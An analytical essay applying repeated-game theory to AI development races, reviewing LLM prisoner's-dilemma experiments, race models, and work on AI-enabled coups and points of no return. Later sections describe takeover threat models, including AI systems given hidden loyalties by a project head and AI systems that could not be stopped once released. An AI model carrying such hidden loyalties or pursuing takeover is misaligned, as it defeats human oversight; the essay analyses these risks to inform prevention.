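In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) varied how much of the future each decision took into account. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds against each other, after which each further round had a 75 percent chance of happening. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other lost 5.

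Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model answered directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move and then chose what was best for the current round. In the third, it guessed which strategy the partner was following, and a separate program simulated future rounds to find the best response. All the prompts told the model to expect a partner who would cooperate, punish a defection for three rounds and then forgive.

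In rounds 190 to 200, over 20 repetitions, the copies followed the cooperative path 99.5 percent of the time with the third method and never with the other two. The second method failed, as expected, because defecting always pays more in the current round. The third method's results show that calculating future payoffs can produce cooperation, but a program outside the model did the calculating. When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, they still followed the cooperative path 73 percent of the time with the third method, 15 percent with the second and never with the first.

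Kang's design also includes fixed-length games for comparison, but the results section gives figures only for the random endings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed-length games appear to last two rounds, according to an appendix, while the random games last 203 rounds on average. Comparing the two would mix the effect of a known end with the effect of a much shorter game, a problem that Dal Bó's design avoided.

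A longer expected future did not always help models in the trust game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, played by Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max. Yue and colleagues varied the average game length from 3.3 to 20 rounds. Most models earned the most per round when games averaged about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also close to its highest at that length. When the average was longer, some models did better and others worse.

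With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if players expect at least half a later round on average, and even the shortest games offered more than two. The theory therefore allows cooperation at every length tested and gives no reason for it to decline in longer games. In a similarly surprising result with human subjects, Fréchette and Yuksel estimated that people used grim trigger less when they expected longer interactions, even at the same discount rate.

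Chance may also have contributed to the peak, because a match could depend heavily on its opening moves. For example, when matches averaged five rounds, Gemini and DeepSeek played two that each lasted 12 rounds. They cooperated throughout one and defected in almost every round of the other. Only Qwen3 Max and GPT-5 mini scored higher on average than simple programs playing grim trigger and tit for tat.

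Companies have since released models more capable than any of these, and the newer models may respond differently to the horizon. The tested models played very differently under identical conditions, so it is risky to predict how newer ones would play.

### From small stakes to a decisive prize

In one of Dal Bó's games, a student whose partner was defecting gained 12.5 cents by defecting too. In the theory, the threshold for cooperation depends on how large the temptation to defect is compared with the value of continued cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by a billion would leave the threshold unchanged.

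The experiments cover a narrow range on this measure, with payoffs that require players to expect between about 0.4 and 1.2 later rounds. The number could be far higher for someone tempted by control over the world's most powerful technology. The results are therefore more informative about modest breaches, such as skipping a test or delaying a report, than about an attempt to take power.

Average cooperation over a whole game is also a poor guide to a single decisive act. Normann and Wallace's students cooperated in 42 percent of their choices when they knew when the game would end, but a player planning one irreversible move needs only one opportunity. The last round is a closer comparison, and 89 percent of students defected in the last round of Dal Bó's four-round games.

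This is not an estimate of how many leaders would seize power. The students lost nothing by defecting in the last round, and they cost an anonymous partner about 30 cents. Someone who tried to seize power would harm a great many people and could go to prison if the attempt failed. A larger prize strengthens the temptation, but these differences may strengthen restraint, and small-stakes games cannot show which effect is greater.

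Subjects also practice over many games, while the leaders of AI companies will probably face the arrival of transformative AI only once. Experimenters often set aside the first few games because subjects are still learning. In the first games that Dal Bó's students played under each rule, the ending made less difference. They cooperated 26 percent of the time in the single-round games of the die-rolling sessions, 32 percent in the four-round games and 40 percent in games with a random ending that averaged four rounds. Leaders might resemble these beginners, but they also have years to think about the problem and advisers who can explain backward induction to them.

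In all of these games, a player who defected still faced an equally powerful partner if another round took place. No player could end the game and leave the partner unable to respond.

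## Models in which building AI ends the game

In the games described so far, a date, a die roll or a hazard ends play, and nobody gains from the ending. In a race to build transformative AI, however, the ending brings the largest payoff in the game, and the players' choices help decide who gets it. A company that breaks its agreement gains that month and also improves its chance of being ahead when the game ends.

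### A prize that arrives once

Abraham and colleagues built their model around this feature. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and exactly one of them will get there first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into limiting risk. In the simplest version they choose once, and four numbers determine what they get:

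- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives if either of them accelerated. It covers misuse, loss of control over the system, and war.

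Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline, c = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, c = 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Keep to baseline, c = 25 | 60 | 15 |
| Accelerate, c = 25 | 55 | 35 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20, but it also brings the shared cost. If that cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 25, each country should do what it expects its rival to do, and the game is a coordination game. At that cost, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too.

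In the repeated version, the countries choose in every round. AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p, so p is the chance that the race continues. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs above. Otherwise, they collect interim returns from less advanced AI. Each gets C if both kept to the baseline and D if both accelerated. If only one accelerated, it gets F and the other gets E.

Suppose that each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Restraint is then the best reply to a restrained rival if

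(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The bracket is what a country gains at the end by having raced alone. C − F is what it loses by racing in each interim round. The expected number of interim rounds is p/(1 − p), so the condition compares one gain at the end with a series of smaller losses before it.

With c at 10, the bracket equals 20 − 10 = 10. If racing lowers the country's payoff by 1 per round, restraint holds only if the country expects more than ten interim rounds, so the chance of AGI arriving in each round must be below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. With c at 25, the bracket is −5, and restraint holds at any chance of arrival.

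These results assume that a country racing alone earns less in the meantime, perhaps because it diverts money from profitable products. The earlier examples assumed the opposite, where a company that skipped its tests got 5 instead of 3. The answer depends on the sign of C − F.

| Shared cost c | C − F | Chance of arrival per round at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Below 9% |
| 10 | −1 | None |
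| 25 | 1 | Any |
| 25 | −1 | Above 17% |

In the last row, a nearer end strengthens restraint. Racing brings a gain of 1 per round while the race lasts and a net loss of 5 when AGI arrives, so a country will race for the interim gains only if it thinks the end is far off. Short timelines weaken restraint in this model only if a country expects that having raced will bring it a net gain when AGI arrives.

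### Punishment during the race

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries respond to each other. If both follow grim trigger, accelerating for the rest of the race once either has done so, restraint holds if

c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race. Both countries will then bear the shared cost when AGI arrives, and the country gives up the higher interim returns from mutual restraint. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival catches up. The advantage in the race for the prize is now multiplied by 1 − p, because it matters only if AGI arrives in that round.

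This condition lets us add a prize to the game from the earlier sections. The interim returns F, C, D and E are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the highest chance of arrival at which restraint can hold. Its first column is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from having a one-sided advantage when AGI arrives.

| Advantage in the race for the prize | Shared cost c | Highest chance of arrival per round |
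|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 21% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 0 | 8.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 3.0% |

With no prize and no catastrophe, the limit is the familiar 50 percent. A prize of 20 cuts it to 21 percent, and adding a shared loss of 10 from catastrophe brings it back to 50 percent. Raising the prize a hundredfold, from 20 to 2,000, lowers the limit only about sevenfold. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, a country that breaks the agreement has little chance of winning the prize before its rival responds, and it can expect to lose many rounds of cooperation afterwards.

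If rounds last a month, restraint can therefore hold even when timelines are quite short. With an advantage of 200 and no shared cost, it can hold if the median arrival date is at least eight months away. If the rival needed a year to respond, the median would have to be at least about 2.7 years away.

A large shared cost also keeps backward induction from ruling out restraint. Suppose both countries know in which round AGI will arrive and end the game. If c is 25, that round has two equilibria, mutual restraint, which gives each country 60, and mutual racing, which gives each 35. In earlier rounds the countries can therefore threaten to race in the last one, as the players do in Gibbons's example of a game with two final equilibria. If c is 10, racing is the only equilibrium in the last round, so a known date would rule out restraint in every round.

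### What the RAND model holds fixed

Two of the model's assumptions favour restraint. First, the chance that AGI arrives is the same whether or not the countries race, so racing changes who wins but does not make AGI arrive sooner. Second, no lead carries over from one round to the next, so a country that raced for ten rounds against a restrained rival would be level with it again as soon as the rival accelerated.

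Dropping the first assumption, so that racing can make AGI arrive sooner, gives a patient country a reason not to hurry. In the model, the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, so hurrying only reduces the returns a country earns in the meantime. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10 percent each round and a country racing alone earns 5 a round. It expects nine interim rounds, worth 45 in all. If its racing raised the chance to 20 percent, it would expect only four, worth 20. But a country that wanted AGI soon, for its medical uses or because it feared a war in the meantime, would have a reason to race even without a rival.

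Dropping the second assumption is clearly bad for restraint. If a lead persists, one undetected round of racing may decide the outcome, and a rival that accelerates in response will already be behind.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of AGI arriving may rise as knowledge accumulates, but leave that case to later work. If their payoffs were combined with a rising chance of arrival, restraint could unravel from the later rounds if racing is advantageous at the end, but a large enough shared loss would make racing less attractive as AGI approaches.

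### Short races and long ones

A lead does persist in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a prize of 10,000. At each step they also share a market worth 4. Following safety rules costs 1 per step, and a developer that ignores them works one and a half times as fast. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. If others catch it breaking the rules at any step, it earns nothing from that step.

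The length of the race changes what the developers mainly compete for. If the race lasts 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than developers earn from the market. If it lasts a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, and the developers care almost entirely about their current income.

In the short race, if we ignore the small market income, two safe developers share the prize and average 50 each per step. A lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time and averages 150, while its safe rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers average 75 each. The averages for unsafe developers must then be reduced by the chance of disaster.

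If all developers behave alike, safety is better when its payoff of 50 exceeds 75 times the chance of avoiding disaster, that is, when the chance of disaster is above 33 percent. But a developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival compares 50 + 0 with (150 + 75) times the chance of avoiding disaster, and prefers safety only if the chance of disaster is above 78 percent. Between these two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. If unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

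Reciprocity does not help in the short race. Han and colleagues include developers who play tit for tat, but against an unsafe rival, such a developer falls behind in the first step and stays behind, so the rival still takes the prize. In the RAND model, copying a rival's pace can restrain the rival because it restores equal chances, but here it cannot restore them because the developer is already behind.

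The two kinds of race differ most clearly in how monitoring affects them. Suppose unsafe developers have an even chance of being caught at each step. In the million-step race, the payoffs imply that always being safe beats always being unsafe, however small the chance of disaster. In the 100-step race, the same monitoring hardly changes the 78 percent limit, because the half of their income that unsafe developers lose is small compared with the prize they could soon win.

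The model supports the claim that short races are dangerous. The developers in the model imitate whoever is earning more, and a shorter race raises the prize per step. They do not reason about the last step, so the danger does not come from backward induction.

Han and colleagues also conclude that unsafe conduct can be better for everyone when disaster is unlikely. This conclusion depends on averaging earnings over the steps each developer needs, so that finishing in two thirds of the time makes the same prize count for 50% more. If total earnings mattered instead, two developers competing for the prize in a short race would gain nothing collectively by both being unsafe. "Everyone" also means only the developers, and leaves out a public that might suffer from a disaster and would have no share in the prize.

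*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom. Arranging developers on a regular grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference to how common unsafe conduct was. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe conduct became less common in both short and long races. This effect depends on habits spreading from well-connected developers to the others. The simulations used between 100 and 1,024 developers, but only a handful of companies are close to building transformative AI, so the well-connected ones may have few others to influence.

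### A catastrophe that both sides share

In the RAND model, a large enough shared catastrophe makes restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. In its model, two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a deployment cost and, if the system proves safe, takes the prize. If it proves unsafe, both players suffer the catastrophe.

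Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, and there is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe. The table shows a player's expected payoff for three possible catastrophes.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 |

In every row, deploying first is better by 70 than letting the rival do it. The catastrophe appears in both columns and cancels out, so making it worse does not reduce the incentive to be first. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With a catastrophe of 1,000, this range runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a larger catastrophe widens it.

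Tan argues that the AGI race differs from nuclear deterrence because a side that refrains from striking first can expect to avoid the catastrophe, while a side that refrains from building AGI has no such protection if the other side builds it.

The result depends on leaving out the last column. Tan compares leading with following, and leaves the value of continued waiting to future research. But if neither player deploys, each gets 0, which is much better than −130. A player facing a catastrophe of 1,000 should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy otherwise. For a catastrophe of 10,000, the threshold is 96.5 percent. So if restraint by both sides is a real possibility, a worse catastrophe does deter deployment. Waiting may also make deployment safer, since in Tan's model more time spent on safety research raises the chance that a system is safe.

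Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice to start a race, whereas this model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. This difference does explain why the two results differ. Leaders who are certain that someone will deploy AGI soon need to consider only Tan's first two columns, while those who believe that everyone might wait also need to consider the third. A short timeline could push a leader towards the first belief if the leader thinks AGI will arrive on a particular date whatever anyone does.

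A player has even more reason to deploy first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. The advantage of deploying first then rises from 70 to 170 if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and to 1,070 if it means a loss of 10,000. The players most worried about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to get ahead of a rival they distrust.

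One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half, being first would bring no gain, only the cost of deployment. In the example with a catastrophe of 1,000, the loser's share would have to be about 49 percent for players to deploy only when doing so benefited them jointly. This is an example of how a generous settlement after the last round could support restraint before it, and it too depends on the winner's willingness to keep the promise.

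*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the possibility of sabotage. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does best to sabotage the other. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier to sustain, but in Root's analysis it makes the problem worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough and the option of a preemptive strike. A rival becomes a greater threat as it progresses, so a country has a reason to act before the rival is too strong to stop.

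Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. The two sides then share a potential loss, as in the RAND model. The pessimistic results depend on sabotage being practical, and governments might prefer other ways to protect themselves. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

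### An insider who tries to seize power

All of these models treat a country or a company as a single player. But the person most able to misuse an advanced AI system may be someone inside the organisation that controls it, acting against colleagues and the state as well as rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt a coup. It covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

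Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many other people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters recruit them. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, hoping the claim will come true because soldiers believe it. A small part of an army can succeed this way if the rest are unsure of one another. This rarely works in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

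Plotters also need people's cooperation after they seize power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. People who work for a new ruler, pay it taxes or keep its services running can withdraw their help.

AI could remove both kinds of dependence. Forethought describes three ways in which this might happen:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A head of state might do this quite openly, by arguing that military systems ought to obey their commander.
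- The head of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, and these could pass it on to the systems they help to build, including military ones.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons.

Davidson thinks this also makes a coup by a company more plausible. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to seize a state. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and a single company might supply the AI for all of them. A coup might succeed even if only a tenth of the systems obeyed the plotter, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

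Forethought points out that AI could replace even a coup's loyal supporters once the coup had succeeded. Supporters who foresaw this would have less reason to help, but a leader with capable enough AI systems would need them less.

### When an attempt would pay

An attempt to seize power is a single gamble, so a simple comparison can replace the long sums of a repeated game. For a leader who cares only about personal gain, an attempt pays if

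chance of success × prize > yearly value of good standing × expected years left + value of ending honest.

Good standing is the income, influence and respect that the leader gets by keeping to the rules. The value of ending honest is what a leader who kept to the rules until the end would still have afterward, such as a share in the new wealth, personal freedom and a clear conscience. The comparison assumes that a leader who fails loses all of this but suffers no further harm.

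Suppose an attempt has a 5 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each year of good standing is worth 1. The attempt then has an expected value of 5. A leader who expects 20 more years would give up at least 20 by trying and should therefore refrain. A leader who expects only two more years would give up 2, plus the value of staying honest to the end, and should refrain only if that value is more than 3.

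With shorter timelines, the value of staying honest therefore depends less on the years before the end and more on the outcome at the end. Two leaders with the same timeline could reach opposite decisions if one expects a free and very rich society afterwards and the other expects a rival to take everything, as happens in Tan's model. Being honest at the end might be worth a great deal to the first leader and almost nothing to the second.

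Suppose a failed attempt leads to prison, which the leader counts as a loss of 10. An attempt with a 5 percent chance of success is then worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, so it is not worth making even in the final year with nothing to gain from honesty. The next table shows the chance of success above which an attempt is worth making if ending honest is worth 3.

| Expected years left | Failure costs nothing extra | Failure costs a further 10 |
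|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% |
| 5 | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 0 | 3% | 12% |

The threat of prison deters plotters even when the game will end soon, provided a court can still imprison those who fail. But its strength depends on the attempt being likely to fail, and AI systems that raise the chance of success also reduce the chance of facing a court.

The size of the prize matters more than either. If ruling a country were worth 1,000 to a leader instead of 100, a 5 percent chance of it would be worth 50. Twenty years of good standing would not outweigh that, so even with a long timeline, restraint would depend on punishment and on the value of ending honest. The loss of future dealings is decisive only for people who place a moderate value on power. Many others would not want to rule by force at all, so the prize would be worth zero or less to them at any date.

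### Waiting for better odds

A leader who doesn't make an attempt now can wait and make one later, rather than stay honest permanently. If AI systems are becoming more capable and taking over more of the work of employees and soldiers, an attempt next year may be more likely to succeed, and the leader can keep their good standing in the meantime.

Suppose dealings will last five more years, good standing is still worth 1 a year, the prize is 100 and ending honest is worth 3. The leader's chance of success rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. The table gives the total value of each plan as the leader sees it in the first year. In the third column, nothing threatens the leader's position. In the last column, there is a 50 percent chance each year the leader waits that a rival wins first, after which the leader gets nothing more.

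| Year of attempt | Chance of success | Value if position is secure | Value if a rival may win first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15% | 16 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 22 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 33 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 54 | 5 |
| Never | | 8 | 2.1 |

A leader would already gain more from an immediate attempt than from staying honest. But a secure leader does best to behave well for four years and make the attempt in the fifth, while one under strong pressure from rivals does best to act at once, despite the poor odds. Competition can therefore lead to an earlier attempt, and a comfortable lead can make a dangerous leader look trustworthy for longer.

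Tan expects something similar in a race between states that can reliably monitor each other. While neither is close to being able to deploy AGI, both can be careful without much risk of losing. Near the end, when their agreement matters most, the state that is behind may break it for the first time by rushing out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

Good conduct before the end is therefore weak evidence about conduct at the end. Suppose that one leader in ten would seize power given good enough odds and the other nine never would. If all ten behave well until such odds arise, four years of good conduct leave the chance that a given leader is dangerous at 10 percent. If dangerous leaders had a 10 percent chance each year of revealing themselves, four years of good conduct would lower it only to about 7 percent. Good conduct would be stronger evidence about a leader who had passed up an opportunity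 as promising as any likely to come later.

The leader need not be hiding anything during these years. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when a clear opportunity appears. Someone who sincerely promises today never to seize power may not yet have faced the choice, so even a test of the leader's sincerity would not settle whether they will do so later.

A leader's attitude to limits on their own future power may be more informative. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing the most capable systems among several independent parties. In the example above, limits that kept the chance of success at 3 percent would make honesty the better plan in every year, including the last. A leader who plans to wait has a reason to oppose such limits or keep a way around them. Forethought accepts that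 a powerful leader could dismantle many of these limits on the way to seizing power, but argues that no one person could remove others, such as government oversight.

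## Whether anyone could recognise the last decisive move

A leader who plans to seize power once the odds are good enough must judge when that moment has come, and so must anyone hoping to stop the leader in time. A move is decisive if the other players can no longer punish or stop whoever made it. A move can be decisive without anyone realising it. In other cases, only the person making it may know, or everyone may know and know that the others know.

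A leader's temptation to break an agreement depends only on what the leader believes. A leader who wrongly thinks that nobody will be able to respond has the same reason to defect as one who is right, and whether the move is actually decisive affects only what happens afterwards. Defection spreads back to earlier rounds only if the players share this belief and know that they share it.

| Is the move decisive? | Does the leader think so? | Do the others think so? | Likely result if the leader is purely self-interested |
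|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The leader keeps the agreement and the moment passes |
| Yes | Yes | No | The leader breaks the agreement and nobody can respond |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agreement may fail earlier, or the others may act first |
| No | Yes | No | The leader breaks the agreement and the others punish it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agreement fails although dealings could have continued |

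The leader need not be certain. Let q be the chance that the present round is the last, and suppose that otherwise the leader expects m more rounds. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − q)m, so restraint pays if

(1 − q)m ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

If m is 10 and the temptation payoff is the usual 5, a leader would break the agreement only if they were more than 90 percent sure that this was the last round. The threshold falls to 70 percent with a temptation payoff of 9, and to 10 percent with a payoff of 21. A leader who stands to gain a lot therefore needs only a suspicion that the round is the last.

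### The point of no return

A takeover might become unstoppable long before anyone could see it happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that planners should care about the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thought this day might come years before anyone deployed superhuman AI. He gave three examples:

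- A developer has built a superhuman AI system and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Others will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI systems might then take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them.
- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety techniques do. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
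- Persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take the risk seriously, even though AI is not yet good at much else.

In the second and third examples, nobody has to do anything momentous on the day the chance disappears. The same could be true of a human leader's bid for power. If a company's staff can restrain its head only by threatening to leave, they lose that power when AI systems can do their work. The head might not break a promise until a year later, but the decisive move would have been an ordinary-looking decision to automate some jobs.

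Readers who commented on the post doubted that any such day exists. One compared the problem to stopping a falling ball with a net. A stronger net can stop the ball later in its fall, so nobody can say when it becomes too late without first saying what means they have. People might also lose influence gradually over many years. Kokotajlo had partly granted this at the end of the post, where he allowed that people might lose control gradually and might already have begun to. In reply to the comments, he added that he meant the date on which a particular group loses most of the influence it has now.

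By this definition, the point of no return comes at different times for different groups. A company's staff might lose their leverage over its leader in one year, its investors in the next and its government several years later, if at all. Each group would have to guess the others' dates as well as its own, which makes it hard for any single date to become common knowledge.

### A secret model and a growing dependence

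*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, describes a company called OpenBrain that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. The model lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI, and by January 2027 a successor lets it improve them at three times the pace without AI. Better algorithms make up about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power makes up the rest, so the two models would raise the overall pace to about 1.25 times and twice the ordinary rate, respectively.

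A six-month lead over a rival with no such help would grow to the equivalent of nine months after a year at the slower of these rates, and to eighteen at the faster. At some point the lead might become too large for rivals to close. The company might have made this inevitable when it trained the model, when it decided to keep it private, or when it gave it more computing power some months later. There might be no launch to mark the moment, because OpenBrain updates the successor every day and never really finishes training it.

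Rivals in the scenario have just as much trouble with timing. China's leaders think they can steal OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, because the company would then tighten its security. They can steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk the company improving its security first.

Evidence about real internal research is starting to appear. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

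*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A company could also speed up without extending its lead, since its rivals may be speeding up too. To tell whether the company had pulled decisively ahead, an executive would need to know what was happening inside the other companies.

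Dependence on a single company could grow without any secrecy. A government might first use the company's systems for paperwork, then for analysis, and eventually dismiss the officials who used to do the work. It could easily reverse each step at first, but less easily once people with the necessary skills had gone. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, discuss an extreme version of this problem. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew was never written down.

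Suppose staff, customers and regulators can together impose a penalty of 2 units a month on a company that breaks a promise, and that this power shrinks by 10 percent each month as they come to depend on its systems. A company that breaks a promise now loses 1.8 next month, 1.62 the month after, and so on, for a total of 18. That total falls by 10 percent for each month the company waits before breaking the promise. If the breach gains it 2, the penalties are large enough to deter it for about 21 months. If the breach gains it 6, they deter it for about 10 months, and if it gains 12, for about 4.

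Even if the company's critics lose influence gradually, there is a last date on which they can deter each kind of breach. The most tempting breaches become worthwhile first, unless they also carry larger penalties. Nobody would notice these dates as they passed, and two people who disagreed slightly about how fast the critics were losing power could disagree by months about when a breach became worthwhile.

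### Signs that the end is near

Some people expect the situation to become clearer towards the end. *AI endgame*, a short online post, draws on board games, where players near the end have fewer moves to consider and can calculate the consequences instead of relying on rules of thumb. Its author expects AI companies to gain similar "strategic clarity". They would know which companies were ahead and by how much, and whether a small lead made a large difference. They would also be more aware of the risks.

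This might make cooperation newly possible. A company about to deploy a powerful model could show its rivals that it had one, and ask them to be partly open about their own work in return. It could not make this offer before it had the model.

Commenters on the post raised several doubts. New abilities may keep appearing unpredictably as models grow, or progress may depend on insights nobody can foresee. Wars and elections may be better comparisons than board games, and they do not obviously become clearer towards the end. Even chess games often finish before the endgame.

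Clarity about the last decisive move would not necessarily strengthen restraint either. In a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge of which round is last allows defection to spread backward to earlier rounds. Such clarity helps more when racing would bring a large enough shared catastrophe, as in the RAND model's coordination game. A demonstration followed by mutual openness could then assure each country that its rival will hold back too. But a rival that had doubted that little time was left would also learn this from the demonstration.

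People might also recognise the end by a milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company will face that choice, so observers would have to infer the date from research speed, staff surveys and similar evidence, most of which companies keep private.

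Anthropic's experience suggests how hard that inference can be. The company has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR was writing almost four months after that date and had seen extensive private data.

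A more visible milestone is what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls self-sufficient AI. These would be AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and expand without human labour. Much of the evidence would be public. Cotra would watch for better robotic hands, rising production of humanoid robots and more automation in chip factories. Lee would look especially at what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them.

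Cotra and Lee still disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

AI self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a warning about a human leader, who would need only AI that could do without the people who might object, not AI that could survive without humanity. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests tracking how many people AI systems still depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, she says, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough to support an AI takeover. Lee doubts that it will fall that far soon, because people still have to do the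 last 1 percent of many jobs in scattered places, such as a particular mine in Chile.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts of the endpoint back and forth. Such forecasts might be expected to settle if the endpoint were becoming easier to predict. The table, drawn from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, gives the years by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was an even chance that artificial general intelligence would have arrived.

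| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast had shortened even faster in 2020. His median was roughly 2050 at the start of the year, and by November he gave about a 50 percent chance that the point of no return would come by 2030.

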